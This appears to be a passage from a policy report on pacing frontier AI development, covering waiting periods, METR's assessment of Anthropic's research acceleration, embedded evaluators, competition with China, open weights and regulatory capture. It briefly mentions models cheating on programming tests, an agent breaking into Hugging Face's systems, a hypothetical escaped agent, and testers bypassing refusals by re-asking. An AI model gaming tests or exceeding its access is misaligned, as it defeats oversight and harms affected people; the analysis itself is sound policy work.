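Anthropic's voluntary steps in November show three ways to decide when a delay ends. Its 14-day wait ends automatically. Its pause on general releases lasts until its filters against misuse improve. It also postponed the main stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, to strengthen security and alignment, and may postpone it further. A fixed period is easy to check, and a developer can't shorten it with a clever safety argument, but it ends even if nobody has learned anything. A condition keeps the pause in place until the work is done, provided someone other than the developer decides when it is done. A law could combine the two by requiring a minimum wait and then a test.

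The six-week postponement is a real sacrifice by Amodei's account, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he describes all these steps as experiments, so they are weak evidence of how companies would behave under a permanent limit.

### Can a law define recursive self-improvement?

Critics say a limit on recursive self-improvement would lack an enforceable definition. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) raises the related question of what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. People use the term differently. Amodei used it in September for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he said was starting to happen across the industry. Parekh reserves it for the last of three stages. In the first, people design the experiments and write the code with AI's help. In the second, AI does most of the work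 under human supervision, which is where he thinks the industry is now. In the third, AI designs, trains and tests its successor with no human involved.

A ban on the last stage would be easy to evade, because a company could keep one person to approve each step without reading much of the work. A ban on the second stage would outlaw the way the leading companies already work. Between the two, there is no obvious point at which a court could call supervision inadequate. Regulators could require a minimum number of hours of human review, but those hours would cover a smaller share of AI-written work as its volume grows.

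A waiting period is much easier to enforce than a rule that depends on a definition of self-improvement. It restricts what people may do with a particular model during a particular period, so an inspector only has to check whether anyone used the new model for forbidden research. A company could keep the model on separate computers, give access only to approved safety and security teams, and log every request.

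The boundary between safety research and capability research is still a problem. Suppose a safety team asks the new model why an older one cheats on programming tests. The model finds a flaw in the training process, and the team fixes it. The older model now cheats less and writes better programs, so the same work has made it both safer and more capable. Forbidding such work would lose some of the benefit of waiting, but allowing it would give companies a reason to describe more of their research as safety research. An approved list of projects, with an outsider checking samples of the logs, could limit this but would still require judgement calls.

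The critics are right about a rule that forbids recursive self-improvement itself. Their objection is weaker against a rule that delays the use of named models, even though that rule would allow some capability research.

### What METR could measure at Anthropic

A direct cap on the rate of progress would be harder to enforce than a required wait. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available test of whether outsiders can measure that rate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

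They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had been growing 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

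Suppose a law had capped progress at twice the historical rate. The true figure could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 times that rate, so the government could not have proved a violation and Anthropic could not have proved compliance. The outcome would have depended entirely on who had the burden of proof.

It would also depend on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this drop might be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. A legal cap would have to fix one method in advance, and developers would then have a reason to score badly on it, which is the opposite of their incentive now.

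A rule aimed only at progress caused by AI would also need an estimate of AI's share of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80 percent, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. A limit set at twice the old pace would then apply if the law counted all progress, but not if it counted only AI's share.

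Lawmakers could cap training compute instead, which is much easier to measure. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so a limit triggered by such growth would have missed it. Compute used for experiments may be a better target, though a company that gets better at choosing experiments can still make more progress with the same compute.

Despite these difficulties, the assessment could still be useful for regulation. It found good evidence of a large change and, as Lorica reports, no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That could justify starting a waiting period or a closer inspection, for which a rough estimate is enough. It would be much weaker support for a fine that depended on whether a company's pace was 1.9 or 2.1. At eleven weeks, or 77 days, an assessment this thorough could also take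 as long as the waiting period itself.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. The assessment included a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

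Anthropic's reason for withholding details is serious if the aim is to reduce racing, because an explanation of how a company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same. But the company making this argument also benefits from secrecy, and readers can't judge whether it removed more than it had to. The government could solve part of this by requiring companies to give a regulator the full version and allowing them to publish a redacted one.

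METR's work also showed why someone needs to read the private documents. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the risk report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

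The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to a doubled pace, which is one of the tests for the company's threshold on automated research. A rival or regulator with only the public report would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than its own staff did.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. These evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. In the model of hidden capabilities discussed earlier, outsiders with this kind of access make restraint easier to sustain because a company can't race in secret for long.

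The terms for independent evaluators vary. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

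For a rule about pace, delaying an evaluator's report may matter more than redacting it. If a company breaks a 60-day wait and the report comes out three months later, the company will already have gained any advantage from breaking the rule. An agreed scope can also be a problem if it leaves out the team that is cheating. Employee-like access is better here because evaluators can follow a lead into parts of the company that nobody thought to include. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during its assessment.

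Embedded evaluators would be most useful for checking a waiting period. They could find out when training ended, who had access to the model, and what those people asked it to do, which is a much smaller task than estimating how fast a company is progressing. They could also tell the public whether the company had complied without revealing how its research works. If METR found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had complied, each company would have some reason to believe the other was waiting too, even without seeing its records.

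For this to work, rivals have to trust the evaluators, and the evaluators have to be able to keep their access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It still depends on the company for access, at least until a law requires companies to grant it. That might make evaluators reluctant to publish a damaging report or complain about redactions. Amodei's third principle would reduce this pressure by legally requiring companies to admit evaluators, especially if a public body assigned evaluators to companies.

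He compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors act for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, but METR has no such power. Even supervisors with that power can be too slow. In its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. An evaluator who discovers that a developer has broken a speed limit would need an official who can act within days, but under the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, the company still decides whether to stop.

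## Developers and countries the rule does not reach

A US mandate would give American officials no authority over a developer in Beijing, even if they could stop one in California within days. Opponents of a national mandate often treat this as a decisive objection, and some supporters worry about it too.

### The case against slowing down alone

The argument against a national rule is that it would slow only the developers it binds, while rivals abroad kept going at their usual speed. The American lead is short enough that those rivals would close it and set the pace. They would be less careful or answer to a hostile government, so the rule would leave the world in more danger than before.

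Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could erase that lead (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that ranked above most American ones, and Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race" (Constantin, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, 2026).

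*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects similar statements. President Trump described AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership", and OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI, which is now among the companies asking Congress for mandatory rules, thus helped to popularise the argument against them. Amodei also wants rules, but he accepts the last step of that argument, writing in September that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

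In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A lead could be in many capabilities, and it is unclear how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

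Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concludes instead that the gap "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). In March, Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent. Both findings can be right, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. The 2025 edition took this comparison from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the new figure has the same basis, 2.7 percent is about 40 points on a scale where the best models score around 1,500, and people would prefer the leading model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Votes on ordinary questions may not reveal a difference that matters a lot on hard ones.

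Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, is an example. Some analysts thought it could narrow the gap with American models to within "weeks", according to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). A few days later, American and British government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of how often models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

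Sacks's estimate is therefore about right for released models. American developers have stronger models they haven't released, so the full lead may be longer. Even so, it is short compared with the delays a strict rule could cause. The 60-day wait that Amodei suggests could add about a year of delay over six generations of models, which is more than the average lead. A rule strong enough to give developers much more time for safety work could use up the whole lead, unless slowing American developers also slows Chinese ones.

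### Copied outputs and exported chips

A rule that binds only American developers might still affect Chinese ones, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) notes that the technique is fairly common in the industry, but that Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using it illicitly. They allegedly used thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs.

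Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese developers when a rule halves the Americans' speed. Over the next year, the Americans make six months' worth of normal progress. If the part of Chinese progress that comes from copying the Americans slows along with them, how much the Chinese gain depends on how large that part is.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress | Chinese progress in the year | American lead after a year | Time until the lead is gone |
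|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months' worth | 1 month | 14 months |
| Half | 9 months' worth | 4 months | 28 months |
| All | 6 months' worth | 7 months | Never |

The true share is uncertain, and it would fall as Chinese developers caught up, because there is less to gain from copying a model that is barely ahead. A developer can stay close to the leader by copying, but it needs its own research to take the lead.

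Distillation also affects which kind of delay is safest, because a Chinese company can copy only a model it can use. A law that delays an American release by 45 days also delays the copying, while the American company can continue its research. But if a law allows the release and bars the company from using the model for research, foreign developers can start learning from the model before the company does. A legislature worried about China would do better to delay both release and research use.

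Chinese developers also depend on imported chips. According to The Decoder, a 2026 Anthropic paper cites an analysis which found that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close to the frontier by smuggling chips, renting American ones in foreign data centres and distilling American models. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap.

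If so, the United States could adopt a strict safety rule and protect its lead by enforcing its export controls better. Anthropic gains commercially from weaker Chinese rivals, so its claims need checking, but the hardware gap is large. Controls may not be able to hold the lead steady, however. The gap in models has stayed within months despite years of controls, which Anthropic attributes to leaks in the controls. Policy has also been inconsistent. Six days after Chhabra testified, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. A government that thinks competition with China makes safety rules too risky has an even stronger reason not to sell China the chips.

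Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had breached the controls by using Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) noted in July that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the claim.

### Reaching foreign companies through the market

A country can apply its rules to any company that sells there, as the European Union does. Whether the company complies depends on how much it wants the customers. In early 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded the Chinese developer DeepSeek to suspend downloads of its chatbot app. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. When Italy's regulator asked about personal data, DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the regulator then ordered a block.

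Both cases concerned personal data, which a company can handle differently in each country. A safety rule about training is harder to impose from abroad, because a developer has only one training process for all its customers. It would have to change that process everywhere or give up the market. A developer might make the change to keep its American and European customers, but one that earns most of its money in China could decide they weren't worth it. It could also keep its strongest model at home for research and sell an older, compliant one abroad.

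If the United States banned Chinese models outright, developers elsewhere would go on using them. A commentary on Kimi K3 in ChinaTechNews argues that the ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage and damage safety talks with Beijing.

American companies could also try to avoid the rule by moving abroad, but it would still apply to everyone who sells in the United States, and they would still want American customers. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Leaving the United States would be much harder, because a company would be moving away from most of its staff, investors and data centres. Caixin Global (2026), citing the Stanford report, puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

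A more realistic danger is that a company stays but moves the restricted work abroad. It might use a subsidiary to train a model or run automated research in a Gulf state. A rule that applied only when a company offered a model to Americans wouldn't cover this. Congress could close the gap by applying the rule to the company and everyone it controls, wherever they operate. Alternatively, because the United States already controls exports of advanced chips, it could require any foreign data centre that buys them to follow the same safety rules. This would give an American mandate unusual reach as long as the chips have no good substitute.

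### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download their weights and run them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use it, ban abusive users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its training to refuse harmful requests. A regulator's power to recall a model is useless after that, so any rule has to apply before the weights are public.

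The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated networks. The models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On one simulated network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got as far as an Anthropic model released less than seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again. A long run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for the Anthropic models.

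If an American law makes developers put strong filters on a model that can hack, criminals may have an unfiltered model of similar ability about six months later. Epoch AI finds that the lag in general ability has averaged only four months since January 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 is close to the best American models in ability but far behind them in safety.

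The filters still give defenders time. The institute describes the gap as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. This time helps most with software flaws, which companies can often repair within months, and less with biological weapons, where a vaccine or a new way to screen DNA orders may take years. The institute cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

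Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in its response when OpenAI's agent broke into its systems. A rule against all open-weight releases would give up this benefit without affecting Chinese developers. A narrower rule could require every developer to test its models with their safeguards removed, and forbid release only above a set level of danger. But it would keep the most dangerous models off the internet only if China adopted a similar rule.

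### What a lead is for

People who want rules have two replies to the China objection, and the two are hard to reconcile. The first is that a lead is valuable because a developer can use some of it for safety work. A country seven months ahead can take four months to test and secure its models and still be three months ahead. But it can use those four months only once, unless export controls or faster research restore the lead.

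Abiri argues against giving up safeguards to win the AI race, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it makes sense only if extra speed produces a durable lead, regulation slows innovation a lot, and racing ahead without safeguards improves national security, and he rejects all three assumptions.

He argues that a lead would not last, citing an earlier Stanford figure that the performance gap shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. This is good evidence that rivals catch up, but it also counts against a national rule, because an American safeguard would protect people only briefly if abilities spread that fast.

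His evidence on innovation is weaker. In a pilot of an American risk management framework, 67 percent of participants said it streamlined their work. Financial technology companies raised 15 percent more money after entering regulatory sandboxes. But that framework is voluntary, and a sandbox lets companies try products under supervision, often with lighter rules. Neither result is much evidence of how innovation would fare under a law that could make a developer stop training for six months.

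The security argument is the most important, because a disaster may spread beyond the country that caused it. Abiri thinks deregulation first gives adversaries better tools for cyberattacks and disinformation, then puts biological weapons within reach of small groups, and finally encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control.

Suppose that only the first project to build a very powerful AI matters, and that an American project without safeguards has an 80 percent chance of finishing before a Chinese one and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it does. Suppose also that safeguards would cut its chance of disaster to 4 percent and its chance of finishing first to 60 percent. If the Chinese project would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster after finishing first, safeguards on the American project lower the total chance of disaster from 10 percent to 6.4 percent.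 They reduce the total unless the Chinese project's chance of disaster is above 28 percent, nearly three times that of an American project without safeguards.

However, safeguards also raise the chance of a Chinese victory without a disaster from 18 to 36 percent. Someone who considers that outcome more than a fifth as bad as a disaster would prefer to race. This comparison is the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, applied to countries. Much of the dispute between Sacks and Abiri is probably about how careless a Chinese developer would be and how bad it would be for China to win.

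### China's own rules

Since August 2023, China has had national rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Those whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, officials can keep a chatbot off the market, a power that none of the three American states has. But the accompanying technical standard deals mostly with political content, discrimination, privacy and other legal rights. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they hardly apply to the automated research that Amodei worries about most.

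China's official guidance now addresses catastrophic risk more directly. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, covers loss of human control. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Neither sets a capability threshold at which a developer must stop.

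In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, also signed commitments to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous flaws and be more open about what the models can do. Like the White House commitments of 2023, these were mostly about procedure. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, signed the stricter Seoul commitments in 2024 but had not published a framework by late 2025. The closest Chinese equivalent to an RSP is the 2025 framework from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that models should not cross.

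A rival already bound by some rules, even different ones, is easier to bring into an agreement than a rival with no rules. China's government already has the power to make its developers wait, but it has no rule requiring them to wait because of the dangers that concern American safety researchers, and no way to show foreigners that they have done so.

### The September hotline

The two governments took a small step towards this in September 2026. President Xi Jinping visited Washington from the 23rd to the 25th, and both sides announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next round of talks was due in November. *China,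 U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the same terms.

Before the summit, economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The published terms are vaguer and don't define an incident, oblige either country to report one, or limit what developers may build. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

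If an American AI agent escapes and attacks Chinese computers, a quick call on a hotline could prevent a disaster by persuading Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. But someone has to answer, and in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline also doesn't slow anyone down. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 and continued to build nuclear weapons for decades.

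Xi and Trump also see the problem differently. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. China may still reject limits that lock in an American lead. When Amodei called for new restrictions on China alongside his plan for pacing, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted an expert who called his language "hostile" and "groundless". Chip controls may therefore make a joint slowdown harder, even though they would make it safer for America to slow down alone.

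### How bankers solved a similar problem

Bank regulators faced much the same objection in the 1980s. Banks hold capital, mostly their shareholders' money, to absorb losses. After Mexico and other countries stopped paying their debts in 1982, the US Congress wanted banks to hold more capital. American banks replied that Japanese rivals, which held less, would take their business.

A bank that earns $1 on a $100 loan and must hold $8 of capital against it makes 12.5 percent on that capital. A rival that must hold only $4 makes nearly 25 percent, so it can charge borrowers less and still satisfy its shareholders. This gave each country a reason to keep its own capital requirement low, even though a large bank's failure could hurt them all.

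In 1983 Congress told regulators to seek a common standard for bank capital with other countries. Progress was slow until January 1987, when the United States and Britain agreed on one. New York and London were the leading financial centres, and other countries could expect the United States and Britain to apply their standard to foreign banks there. That gave the other countries a strong reason to help write it. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, made up of supervisors from 12 countries, agreed that by the end of 1992 international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary company loan counted at its full value, a home mortgage at half, and a rich country's government bonds at zero.

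Each country wrote the Basel Committee's rule into its own system and enforced it there, because the committee has no power to fine banks and its agreement was not a treaty. American regulators could order a bank to raise more capital, European countries passed a common directive, and Japan relied on its finance ministry. Conditions on market access also helped with enforcement. Since 1991, the Federal Reserve has generally had to check that a foreign bank is adequately supervised at home before letting it open an American branch.

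The agreement raised capital at many large banks, but it didn't work equally well everywhere. Japan let its banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, and much of this vanished when the stock market fell. Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the Americans had mainly wanted to shift costs onto Japanese banks. If they are right, parties can adopt a common minimum standard that doesn't benefit all of them, provided the strongest can make refusing it worse than accepting it.

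A later version, Basel II, let large banks use their own models to measure risk. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, got permission to do this in June 2007. This lowered its capital requirement, and it promptly raised its dividend. Depositors queued to withdraw their money that September. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked banks to assess the same hypothetical loans and found that differences in the banks' methods alone could move a 10 percent capital ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points. Developers that test their own models against their own thresholds have at least as much room to produce favorable results.

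Countries still wait for one another before applying shared rules. Britain postponed its version of the latest Basel banking rules to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. But China's record under Basel is encouraging. It joined the Basel Committee in 2009, and in 2013 the committee's reviewers judged its version of the new capital rules compliant. A year later they found the EU's version "materially non-compliant".

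### What inspectors could check

Cheating on an AI agreement would be harder to detect than cheating on Basel, and quicker to pay off.

| | Bank capital | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Loans and capital in audited accounts | Chips, large data centres and electricity use |
| What they have to estimate | How risky the loans are | What a model can do, and whether its safeguards work |
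| What is easiest to hide | Risks moved off the balance sheet | Internal research, better training methods and distillation |
| How soon cheating pays | Gradually, through higher profits | Possibly within months, through a lead over rivals |
| How to undo a breach | Make the bank raise capital or stop lending | Stop training, but nobody can recall published weights |

Basel also relied on banks wanting branches in New York and London. A developer that publishes its weights needs no branch anywhere.

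An agreement with China would probably have to start with computing power. Satellites can find large data centres, and a register of chips could show roughly how much computing power each company has. A shared cap on computing power per training run would be the easiest to check, but it would have missed the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. A cap on computing power for all research would come closer to catching it, but inspectors would have to tell research apart from serving customers, which uses the same chips.

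Checking that developers wait before using a model for research would require evaluators embedded in the companies. China could appoint its own evaluators, as each country does with bank supervisors, but each government would have to trust the other's. Bank supervisors built that trust over decades of regular meetings. The two countries could start by having their testers assess the same model and compare results. China already has a representative on the panel advising Bengio and colleagues on their international safety report, though that panel reviews published science and has no access to companies' models.

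## Market power, capture and other costs of common rules

Officials writing a rule that covers every developer in every country will still rely on advice from the leading companies, which know the most about frontier models and stand to gain or lose from what the rule requires. That reliance can lead to regulatory capture, in which companies gain so much influence over a rule or a regulator that it serves them instead of the public.

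### Who gains from the rules

Capture often happens when an established company asks the government to require precautions it already takes. The rule costs that company nothing extra, but a newcomer has to pay for the same precautions before it has earned anything.

Several critics saw this in the proposals of autumn 2026. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, since they would make the whole industry adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects an evaluator who works beside its staff for a fifth of their pay to apply for one eventually. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen $52 million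 in 2000. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, which removes one source of pressure, but evaluators may still hope for a better-paid job at Anthropic.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few dominant companies write them. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he calls those companies "a cartel by any other name" and compares their plans to the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chose three rating agencies whose ratings would count in its capital rules. It published no criteria for other agencies to qualify, and the companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. The SEC still recognised only three agencies 25 years later, and those agencies later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

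The SEC's mistake is a good warning for Amodei's idea of licensed third-party testers. A government would repeat it if it licensed only two or three testers and let developers choose and pay them. The government could avoid most of the problem by publishing the entry criteria and assigning the testers itself.

The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) suggests in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* that AI companies have a commercial motive for supporting a moratorium. He argues that customers can switch chatbots so easily that a company that has just paid for a new model loses them as soon as a rival releases a better one. In his account, the companies would like to stop competing, but an agreement to do so would break antitrust law and leave the market to Chinese open-weight models. If the government accepted that superintelligence was an emergency, it could permit the agreement and ban the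 Chinese models.

The motive is plausible, and Doctorow points out that big technology companies have secretly agreed in the past not to hire one another's engineers. But a slowdown would mainly save the companies money on research. Those with similar models could still undercut one another on price, because customers could still switch. Companies could also have this motive whether or not the danger is real. Thompson (2026) allows in *Frontier Overhangs* that the calls for pacing may be both sincere and strategically useful to the companies making them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". This objection is weaker against a mandate than against a private agreement, because a mandate needs no exemption.

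Venture capitalists make a similar case for startups. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to small technology companies in *The Little Tech Agenda*. In July 2026, Horowitz discussed what would happen if a few frontier developers came to dominate AI, and defended open-source models as critical for security, innovation and competition (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in startups and has lobbied extensively. According to Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, it helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws.

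Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, fears that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI support could create an oligopoly. His objection is harder to attribute to self-interest, because as a shareholder he would presumably profit from an oligopoly.

Not all critics want less regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump "a fool" for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

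### What companies have lobbied for

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although leading companies should have welcomed strict safety rules if such rules mainly protected them. Google later complained, in a passage that Abiri quotes, that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major backer of the political fund that Andreessen Horowitz helped launch.

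This record is strong evidence against the idea that the industry invented safety rules to keep out rivals. It also points to a different kind of capture, in which companies accept a law once it requires little more than they already do. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on unsafe releases before it took effect. This kind of capture is the greater danger to efforts to curb racing, because a weak rule doesn't slow anyone. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thinks that racing leads developers to lobby harder for deregulation, or to set their own standards that everyone else ends up following.

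OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may soon have more influence over standards. They are reportedly planning a standards body that could start by early 2027, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Critics fear that it will exclude smaller companies and open-source developers.

Support for slowing down extends beyond chief executives. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement doesn't ask for an antitrust exemption or a licence. Many signatories probably own shares in their employers, so they have a financial stake, but they include the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much smaller company than OpenAI or Anthropic.

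### What compliance costs

Complying with a complicated rule can cost a small company more than developing the product. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company selling high-risk AI would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The study assumed that a typical AI system cost about €170,000 to develop.

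Frontier developers have much larger budgets. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The European set-up cost would be less than 0.05 percent of the cost of one such run.

A frontier safety framework takes much more work than the European system, but even a generous estimate of its cost is small relative to a developer's training spending or revenue. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time. If a developer needed 40 people all year to write its framework, run the tests and deal with auditors, at $500,000 each, it would spend $20 million. That is 2 percent of a billion-dollar training run and 4 percent of revenue for the smallest company that California's SB 53 fully covers. Mills notes that the cost and scarcity of chips already filter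 out most startups before compliance becomes an issue.

Delay could be a bigger barrier than paperwork. Suppose a newcomer spends $100 million a month and has only one model to sell. A 60-day wait before release would cost it $200 million, while an established rival could keep selling its previous model. A wait that applied only to research use would do less damage, because the newcomer could start earning immediately.

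A rule that also covers small companies can make a market more concentrated, as happened under Europe's data protection law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that shortly after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 percent. Websites dropped small suppliers more often than large ones such as Google.

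The revenue threshold in the American state laws prevents most of this, but it also leaves out well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, was valued at $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could train a frontier model and avoid most of SB 53's duties. A threshold based on spending or computing power would cover it and still exempt ordinary startups.

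### Would fewer developers race less?

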